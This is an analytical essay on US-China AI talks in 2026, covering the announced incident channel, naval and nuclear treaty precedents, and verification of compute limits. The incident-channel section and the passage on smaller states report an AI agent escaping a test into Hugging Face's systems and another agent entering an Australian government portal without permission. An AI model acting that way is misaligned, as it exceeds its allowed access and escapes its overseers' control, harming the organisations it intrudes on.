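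Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, points out that nobody signed anything at the Trump-Xi meeting and that, by the US trade representative's account, chip export controls never came up. The headline is a little harsh, because the meeting did lead to official talks four months later. But the two governments had not publicly agreed on the purpose of those talks. Xiao, who supports the talks, criticised Beijing in early September for still having no public agenda, which left Washington to propose most of the topics.

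### Washington, September 2026

The talks began in New York a few days before Xi's state visit, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, but it was only the first of Trump's presidency. Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

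In public, Trump sounded much less interested. On 24 September, hours before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi then stood beside Trump at the White House and called for AI to remain "always under human control", as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported.

*‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in China's account of the private conversation between Trump and Xi, Trump calls AI a matter for "the future of humanity" and supports closer cooperation, which makes him sound more like Xi. Each government thus attributed its own opinion to the other's leader. These one-sided accounts are poor evidence of what the other side accepted, though they are good evidence of what each government wants people to believe.

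The written results are more reliable because they match. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet published late on 25 September, announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council published almost the same sentences the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two texts. The main difference is that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported the White House's announcement that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but Beijing evidently did not feel bound by this.

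The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

A remark by Trade Representative Jamieson Greer seems to contradict all this. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, on a small AI news site, quotes Greer as confirming that the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments". If the quotation is accurate, Greer may have spoken before the White House released the fact sheet. Or he may have meant that the dialogue was not new, which is largely correct, since the leaders had agreed to it in May and officials had already held a session. The agreement to create a channel was new, although Bessent had proposed something similar earlier that week. In either case, the matching texts are better evidence than one official's offhand summary.

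### Shenzhen, November 2026

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke reported in December. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

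These positions are compatible if Trump will accept a few understandings with Xi but not an international regulator. But without knowing what the guardrails are, nobody can tell whether either government has kept to them.

The most striking claim came from Bessent the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries a Reuters account of the television interview, in which Bessent described the agreement in three ways:

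- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version would cover a drone that finds and attacks a single tank by itself. The other two would probably allow it, because one tank is not a major operation. Even the first is unclear, because an officer who releases a hundred drones in the morning is arguably "involved" in whatever they attack that afternoon.

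China's published account does not confirm any of the three. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and for human control of AI in general, but the article does not mention military decisions. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Bessent may have described a conversation accurately, but this commitment is weaker than the one in Lima, which both governments put in writing.

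In the same week, the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons at the CCW's Review Conference. It had already helped delete the human check on targets from the September text. If the Shenzhen agreement meant what Bessent's first version suggests, Washington had an obvious opportunity to support it in a legal text.

The September statements had also promised another exchange under the AI dialogue by November. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel, so the leaders' conversation may have been the promised exchange. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

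### How an incident channel would work

The White House did not define an "incident" in its fact sheet, as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, observes. Neither government has published a design. A working channel would need at least four steps:

1. A company or agency notices that an AI system has done something dangerous and tells its own government.
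2. An official with the authority to do so decides that the other country needs to know.
3. That official reaches a named counterpart, at any hour, and explains which system is involved, what it has done and how to block it.
4. The counterpart warns whoever runs the affected networks and can ask questions.

The main purpose would be to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Xiao worries that a malfunctioning system could trigger retaliation because officials would have too little time and information to find out what had happened. Such an accident occurred in 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face fought it off with the help of an open-source Chinese model.

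Suppose an AI agent running on American servers breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. Before hearing from Washington, Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that it was an accident. They expect that Washington would notify them after 90% of real accidents, and would falsely claim an accident after 10% of deliberate attacks. A notice then raises the chance of an accident to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%.

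If they expect a false claim after 60% of attacks, the same notice raises it only to 39%. The channel therefore works much better if the notice includes details the other side can check, such as records of what the agent did and a way to shut it out.

A channel between governments also makes silence more suspicious. With the first set of numbers, if no notice arrives, the chance that the incident was an accident falls from 30% to about 5%. But the company might not have noticed that its agent had escaped, or might be hiding the escape from its own government. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and researchers understand the most advanced systems but governments have the authority to act in a crisis. The channel could therefore make an innocent accident look worse unless companies have to report incidents quickly to their own governments.

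Governments may also hesitate to use the channel, because a useful warning reveals something about what their best systems can do. The channel would not limit what either country builds or require any safety test. In a stag hunt, a record of prompt and honest notices could gradually make each side more confident that the other is careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, the channel would change very little, since it adds no penalty for cutting back on safety.

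Xiao suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could develop into something more formal. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more skeptical. It argues that both countries need agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up on their leaders' agreements, and that without such agencies the result will be "a channel rather than a process".

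### The comparison with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a more useful precedent for the channel than the nuclear hotline that a ChinaTechNews headline compares it to, because the agreement dealt with accidents and reckless behaviour short of war.

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other at close range, and aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and refrain from mock attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships. The navies exchanged information about incidents and met every year to review complaints.

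The agreement did not limit the size of either navy or where it could sail. Dangerous encounters nevertheless became less common, though they did not stop. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the right to pass through Soviet coastal waters.

| | Incidents at Sea Agreement | AI incident channel, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct | Keep clear, signal, no mock attacks | None |
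| Who causes incidents | Naval crews under orders | Often a private company's system, without anyone intending it |
| Who can see what happened | Usually both crews | Often only the company, at least at first |
| Follow-up | Yearly meeting of the navies | A dialogue without a published schedule |
| Legal form | Binding agreement | Matching announcements |

The naval agreement worked even though the two sides were enemies and kept building ships, so rivalry alone does not rule out an AI version. It prevented incidents mainly by setting rules for how crews behaved, whereas a communication channel only helps after something has gone wrong. An equivalent rule for AI might forbid companies to test hacking agents on computers connected to the internet. Xiao's proposed voluntary list of unacceptable cyber activities would be a step in this direction.

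The two countries' record with crisis communications is discouraging. They have had an agreement on military talks about safety at sea since 1998, but China cancelled a round in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has tended to treat such contacts as a favour it can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when an AI incident would be most dangerous.

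### Restrictions imposed while the talks went on

Both governments kept adding restrictions in the months around the summits. Quartz (2026) reported that while officials planned the September talks, Washington was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and China was discussing curbs on foreign access to its best models. Bessent, who led the American side in the talks, also suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies after a dispute over whether they had copied abilities from American models. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

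Xiao had advised against new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead even though the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days earlier, on 16 November, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

The chip restrictions may undermine the safety talks by confirming China's suspicion that Washington wants to hold it back. Bessent disagreed in his interview, saying that competition would not affect the military agreement and that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The leaders have kept meeting so far, which supports his view, but this is weak evidence because the two sides have asked very little of each other. China might be much less willing to admit inspectors or share test results while the United States is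 tightening its chip controls.

### Whether bilateral talks bypass multilateral rules

No treaty can bind the United States or China without its consent, so any serious global agreement probably requires some understanding between them. Werbach argues that the hardest problems of AI oversight will need both countries' direct involvement.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a bilateral understanding can become a multilateral rule. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other countries then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The treaty would hardly have been possible without this prior agreement between the two rivals. However, the treaty let both rivals keep their nuclear weapons while almost every other country gave up the right to have any.

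Smaller states have reason to fear a similar bargain on AI. Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is a founding member of WAICO, warned at the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. Pakistan also wanted humans to keep control of AI, so it objected to who might write the rules and whom they might exclude, rather than to safety itself.

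A two-country channel would also leave out many potential victims. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission, according to ChinaTechNews. Even if the channel had existed by then, it would not have required anyone to tell Australia. At the same Security Council meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a global alert system, to follow an initial set of small agreements and ways to verify them.

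The European Union has shown its preference mainly by supporting the UN's AI bodies. It has no seat in the American-Chinese talks, although it regulates American companies' models in its own market. If the two powers settled on a standard lower than the AI Act's, their companies could cite it when lobbying for weaker European rules. The two governments have not yet agreed on any standard.

Washington has made clear that it does not see the talks as a first step towards a treaty. When Washington announced the dialogue, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. China calls the UN the main channel for AI governance and has founded WAICO, so it is less likely to regard the bilateral talks as a replacement for wider ones. Trump and Xi agreed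 to the talks in May, before WAICO's launch in July. The dates therefore do not support the claim, made by Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times, that Washington sought the talks because it feared China's growing influence after the launch.

Even on the American view, the talks do not yet meet the test for forum shopping. The two countries have chosen a venue that suits them, but this has not weakened any stricter process on civilian AI. The risk is greater with military AI, where many states are trying to negotiate binding rules. The talks would obstruct those negotiations if American diplomats began to argue in the CCW that the Shenzhen understanding, an unwritten promise between two governments, made a treaty unnecessary.

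The Lima statement would be an easy place to start if the United States and China wanted their understandings to support wider rules. Both have already accepted the wording, and other nuclear-armed states could join them. Neither country supported a 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, but that resolution went further than the Lima statement, so their votes do not prove that they would reject one limited to what they agreed in Lima.

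## Designs for agreements that withstand evasion and mistrust, 2020 to 2026

The understanding that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen gives neither country a way to check on the other. Researchers have proposed several ways to make AI agreements more durable. Some proposals concern which bodies should write the rules, while others would change what a country gains by staying out or cheating. A rival school would rely on threats instead of agreements.

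### One central body or many

The obvious remedy for forum shopping is a single forum. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, weighed this idea against the history of trade and environmental treaties. A central AI organisation would carry more authority than scattered ones. The World Trade Organization, for example, became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Small delegations would have fewer meetings to attend, and treaties would be less likely to contradict each other. The ozone treaty, for instance, encouraged companies for years to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, even though these are powerful greenhouse gases.

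Central bodies are slow to set up. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for three years, then waited another eight for it to take effect. Central bodies are also easier to lobby, because lobbyists need to win over only one organisation. A body that demands a lot from its members will struggle to attract them. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement cut back its legal duties so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

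Cihon and colleagues thought that a well-designed central body could deter forum shopping but that a badly designed one could be worse than none. They did not take a position on whether to create one. They also warned that the real obstacle may be disagreement between powerful states, which a new organisation would not remove. A new organisation also would not stop a dissatisfied country from founding another, as China did with WAICO.

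Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, consider a central body unrealistic because countries see AI as a source of advantage over each other and AI raises so many different problems. They would strengthen the existing bodies by getting them to share information, align their goals and settle conflicts, with the OECD supplying expert advice for now. Their model is climate policy, where governments turned to more decentralised action after the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009. They concede that companies can already shop among four organisations that write technical standards for AI, and that members of a loose system can break their promises.

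In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings commentary, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) compare good AI governance to the internet, which has no central authority and can send data around a broken link. If one forum stalls, governments can make progress in another. But governments can also switch forums to avoid strict rules they dislike.

*Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a more resigned argument, treating incompatible national rules as a fact that companies must learn to work with. It mostly covers how banks, hospitals and city governments adopt AI, where differences between countries' rules are often just an expense.

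Having many venues suits problems that each country can handle for itself, but it suits the most dangerous models less well, because a single careless developer under the weakest rules could harm everyone. For those models, the number of venues matters less than whether a country can gain by choosing the most lenient one.

### Minimum participation clauses

A minimum participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough countries, or the right ones, have ratified it. Article 16 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is one example. In the text published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), it required at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals.

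Such a clause removes a country's risk of being the only one bound. In the earlier stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma, a careful country gets 0 if its rival cuts safety. Each gets 2 if both cut it and 4 if both are careful. Suppose a treaty requiring care takes effect only if both countries ratify it. If both do, each gets 4. If either refuses, the treaty binds neither, so both cut safety and each gets 2. Ratifying therefore never leaves a country worse off than refusing, however little the two trust each other.

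The treaty would still need inspections and penalties once it is in force, because the clause does not help at that stage. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country could get a payoff of 5 by secretly cheating while its rival complied.

Choosing the right threshold for AI is also hard. The UN scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If a treaty required two-thirds of this computing power, the United States and ten small countries could bring it into force without China. China's participation would be necessary only if the threshold were above 85%, and China could then block the treaty by itself.

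When a treaty cannot take effect without a particular country, that country can demand concessions in return for ratifying. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by industrialised countries that had produced 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until all 44 countries it names have ratified it, and it is still not in force.

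Existing AI agreements have much lower thresholds. The Council of Europe's treaty needs five ratifications and WAICO's agreement needs three, and neither requires a leading AI power to be among them. This matters little for WAICO, which imposes almost no obligations on its members. Under a stricter treaty, mild duties such as incident reporting could take effect after a few ratifications, and more burdensome limits only after both the United States and China had joined.

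### Trade measures against countries outside a treaty

The Montreal Protocol also used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Article 4, in UNEP's text of the protocol, required parties to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. It also provided for bans on imported products containing the chemicals.

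Such measures become more powerful as a treaty gains members. Suppose that staying out saves a country 3, and that losing all its foreign trade in the relevant goods would cost it 10. If treaty members account for 20% of that trade, a ban costs the country 2, less than it saves, so it stays out. If they account for 40%, the ban costs it 4, so it joins and adds to the pressure on the next country. A minimum participation clause can ensure that the treaty starts with enough members for the ban to cost outsiders more than they save by staying out.

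Article 4 also contains an exemption that helps against forum shopping. The parties may trade with a non-party if they find that it fully complies with the control measures and it has supplied data showing this. A country that dislikes the treaty for political reasons can therefore avoid the trade ban by complying without joining, but not by joining a rival body with looser rules.

According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, world production of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 23,000 in 2016. The protocol's trade measures explain only part of this decline. Companies also found substitutes for most of the chemicals, and China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties had agreed to help pay poorer countries' costs. Countries competing to build the most capable AI have no equally good substitute for it.

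Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would use similar trade measures for AI. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, much as existing bodies assess countries' rules on aviation, shipping and money laundering. It would work in four steps:

1. The participating countries agree on minimum safety standards.
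2. Each country writes them into law. In one version, its regulator licenses large training runs, the companies behind them and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.
3. The organisation checks whether the country's laws meet the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and can also refuse to sell them chips.

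Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, describe a system in which national regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn company secrets. They suggest that a few major players could start the system and draw others in through trade.

Imposing the trade restrictions could be a condition of certification. Countries usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but under this plan a country that kept trading with the rule-breaker would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one large market left, others could follow until the system weakened or collapsed.

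The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned chemical but cannot tell whether an uncertified AI model helped to design it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem with goods that were made with controlled chemicals but no longer contained them. Article 4 required the parties to study a ban on such goods, and in 1993 they decided it was not feasible. Export controls on chips would be easier to apply, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies make the best ones.

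The plan also leaves out AI that governments build for their armies and intelligence services, so a government could exempt a dangerous project by putting it under military control. And if the United States and China each led a group with its own certificates, the two sets of trade restrictions might push countries into rival blocs without making either group's AI safer.

### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

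A promise or certificate is worth little if nobody can check it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country has accurately described its declared uses of AI chips, and that it has no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or at hidden sites.

The most thorough way to check a declared training run is to repeat parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and records the data used in between. Inspectors then rerun a random sample of these intervals on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the record is probably genuine. If a developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, rerunning 50 random intervals would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of exposing at least one false one.

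But this method cannot reveal training that the developer left out of the record. Inspectors would also need to estimate the chips' total work, for example from their power use, and compare it with the declared amount. Another approach is to record the data that passes between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a device that would do this. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current that a chip draws. Its data include training hidden inside work declared as ordinary service to users, but they come from a single chip, whereas a large training run uses thousands.

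Inspectors can check a chip's location by timing its answers. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a hidden site can be before inspectors are likely to miss it. Together with Baker and colleagues, they give this picture of the main methods:

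| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Differences between a site and its declaration | Ready | Need many staff and are not continuous |
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | Ready | Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Power monitoring | Large, steady electricity use | Ready for rough checks | Cannot by itself tell AI from other heavy computing |
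| Software that classifies computing work | AI training | Ready where operators cooperate | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Location checks | Chips in the wrong country | Needs some engineering | Operators might find ways to fake the signals |
| Devices on network cables | Work that differs from the declaration | Needs research | Unsolved technical and security problems |
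| Rerunning training | False training records | Needs research | Covers only declared work |
| Meters built into chips | Total amount of computing | Needs research | Would take years to design and install |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of breach | Ready | Depend on whether staff will talk |

Ansari concludes that the methods that treaties need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that governance features built into chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work started in January 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then, chip production may be less concentrated in a few companies, which would make it harder to insist on such features.

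Under the 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could tell some missiles apart by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm. Even if inspectors confirmed that a company had tested the right model and reported the score honestly, the test could be too poor to reveal that the model was dangerous.

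### How small a hidden site can be

New chips are fairly easy to track because one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced ones and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Existing chips are harder to account for. According to figures Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to their owners. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

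A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 needs about 10 megawatts and has conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, a classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed the few smaller ones. A site with 100 such chips fits in a 12-metre container. These findings apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a country could conceivably conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although intelligence agencies may be better at finding them than public research suggests.

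The danger from a hidden site depends on how much computing a treaty allows. Suppose each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's top speed. A hidden site would reach different limits on a single training run after these times:

| Limit on total operations | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
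| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could exceed that limit in three days, long before anyone was likely to find it. Two other proposals they examined set the limit at 10²⁷, which the same site would need eight years to reach.

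A generous limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it may not stay useful for long. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists better training methods among the core difficulties of verification. As these methods improve, developers need less computing power to develop the same dangerous capability, so the limit has to come down.

### How much detection is enough

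Inspectors do not have to catch every breach. Suppose a country gains 10 from a breach that nobody detects and loses 40 from one that others detect. If the chance of detection is *q*, the breach is worth on average

10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* = 10 − 50*q*.

Breaching pays only while *q* is below 10/50, or 20%. Even a one-in-four chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

A race makes this harder because it raises the gain. If an undetected breach gains *G*, the chance of detection must be at least *G*/(*G* + 40). The last column of the table doubles the loss from a detected breach:

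| Gain from an undetected breach | Detection needed if the loss is 40 | Detection needed if the loss is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 11% |
| 40 | 50% | 33% |
| 160 | 80% | 67% |
| 360 | 90% | 82% |

These figures are invented, but a government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might well estimate a gain like those in the lower rows. The calculation also assumes that other countries can still impose the penalty. If the breach gave a country overwhelming power, detecting it afterwards would be useless, so inspectors would have to discover the project early.

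Several weak verification methods can be strong in combination. Baker and colleagues recommend six layers: security features in chips, devices on network cables, other sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. If each had only a 20% chance of exposing a breach and they worked independently, together they would expose 74% of breaches (1 − 0.8⁶). That would be enough to deter a breach worth 40. But if a country trained its model at a hidden site without any of the monitoring equipment, only the last three layers would work, and the chance of detection would drop to 49%, just below the 50% needed.

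More checks also produce more false alarms. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions. If such a system wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 permitted jobs, inspectors would have to investigate 50 false alarms. Two governments that distrusted each other might take some of these as proof of cheating, or the inspections as an excuse for spying.

The worry about spying is reasonable because, in some race models, rivals cut safety more when they learn that the race is close. Baker and colleagues therefore favour methods that confirm compliance without revealing the model, its data or its code.

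### Leaving openly instead of cheating

A country that expects inspectors to catch it cheating can withdraw from the treaty first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, perhaps the closest precedent for limits on AI. Either side could leave START on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Russia later suspended its participation in the successor treaty, New START, alleging that the United States had violated it.

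Six months' notice of withdrawal would give less protection in an AI treaty than in a nuclear one, because a country with enough chips could start a forbidden training run the day its duties ended. The 2025 draft treaty would require a year's notice, and the departing country would have to help others confirm that it could no longer develop dangerous AI. As an alternative, the draft suggests chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, which the others could refuse to do if one country left the treaty.

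Both ideas would make leaving far less attractive, but they would also discourage countries from joining, because a government would have to trust the other members not to switch off its chips in an unrelated dispute. Ansari regards this as more a political obstacle than a technical one. One possible safeguard is to require several independent countries to agree before anyone can disable a chip, but Ansari notes that nobody has yet designed such a system in detail.

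### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how countries might restrain each other without a treaty. If one country seemed about to achieve AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Governments that expect such sabotage have less reason to race for dominance. This system does not require countries to trust each other, and it has no treaty rules that they could evade by changing venue.

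Critics such as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but governments have not agreed on how much AI progress would justify an attack on a data centre. If a country keeps copies of its model elsewhere, bombing one site would only delay it. Saboteurs, like inspectors, would struggle to find hidden sites, and the fear of sabotage gives every country a reason to have more of them.

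The greatest danger is that a government misjudges its rival's progress and starts a war. War regularly broke out in the war game that Katzke and Futerman cited.

A treaty could reduce this danger by defining what would provoke a response. The 2025 draft provides for "Protective Actions" against dangerous AI activities, including those of countries that have left the treaty. A threat tied to a published limit is clearer than one that depends on each government's private fears. In the detection example, the threat would increase the loss from a detected breach, but it would work only if others could detect the breach in time.

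### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, considers a binding agreement with real force probably impossible at present. Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each country makes its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does. The two governments also exchange ways of testing for dangerous abilities and warnings about new threats. Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to have a technique that, for example, made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

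Such talks could also correct false beliefs about the other side. American officials could not just take China's word that it was testing for a particular danger, but detailed discussion would often show whether Chinese experts had thought seriously about it. Without such contact, each government is likely to assume the other is racing recklessly. In a stag hunt, better information might be enough to make both sides careful. The incident channel the two countries announced in September would fit this approach.

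Sheehan opposes loosening American chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures, arguing that a government that adopted such measures only as a concession would probably carry them out badly. The argument is fair for research, which requires real effort, but weaker for measures that others can check, such as admitting inspectors, where a reluctant government may still do what it promised.

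Countries can also adopt similar rules without negotiating them. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that governments increasingly worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. Several governments have adopted or are considering pre-release testing and rapid reporting of serious incidents. The title overstates the agreement, since the American testing framework is voluntary and written rules may work very differently in practice. Similar rules would still give a later treaty something to build on.

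Parallel action works best when safety measures require little sacrifice or mostly benefit the country that takes them. A government has much more reason to stop a model from attacking its own power grid than to delay a model for a year to reduce a risk shared by the whole world, especially if its rival would use the year to catch up. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough and would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

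### Which designs address which threat

Most of these designs deal with only one of the two threats:

| Design | Forum shopping | Racing | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central body | Partly, by leaving members fewer alternatives | No | Powerful countries stay out or found another |
| Minimum participation clause | No | Partly, by ensuring that no country is bound before its rival | One country refuses to ratify |
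| Trade measures | Yes, if members control enough trade | Only if the lost trade outweighs the prize | Outsiders form a bloc of their own |
| Verification with penalties | No | Yes, if detection is likely and early | Hidden sites escape notice |
| Threatened sabotage | No | Possibly | A misjudgement leads to war |
| AI safety in parallel | No | Partly, when safety is cheap | A costly precaution would give the rival a lead |

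To address both forum shopping and the United States-China race, an agreement would need to make access to chips and markets depend on verified conduct. As under the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-parties, a country would qualify by its conduct, regardless of which organisation it belonged to, so it would gain nothing by moving to a more lenient one. Inspections would reassure rivals, and the loss of trade would add to the penalty for cheating. For example, if a country stood to gain 40 from an undetected breach and lose 40 if caught, deterring it would take a 50% chance of detection. If losing trade raised the loss to 80, a 33% chance would be enough.

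This combination would put the most pressure on countries that depend on others for chips or customers. It would put less on the United States, which controls much of the chip supply, and on China, which has a huge home market and is building its own chip industry. Both would probably have to accept the system voluntarily, knowing that others could one day use it against them. Trade measures alone could not stop an army from building a model for its own use with domestic chips.
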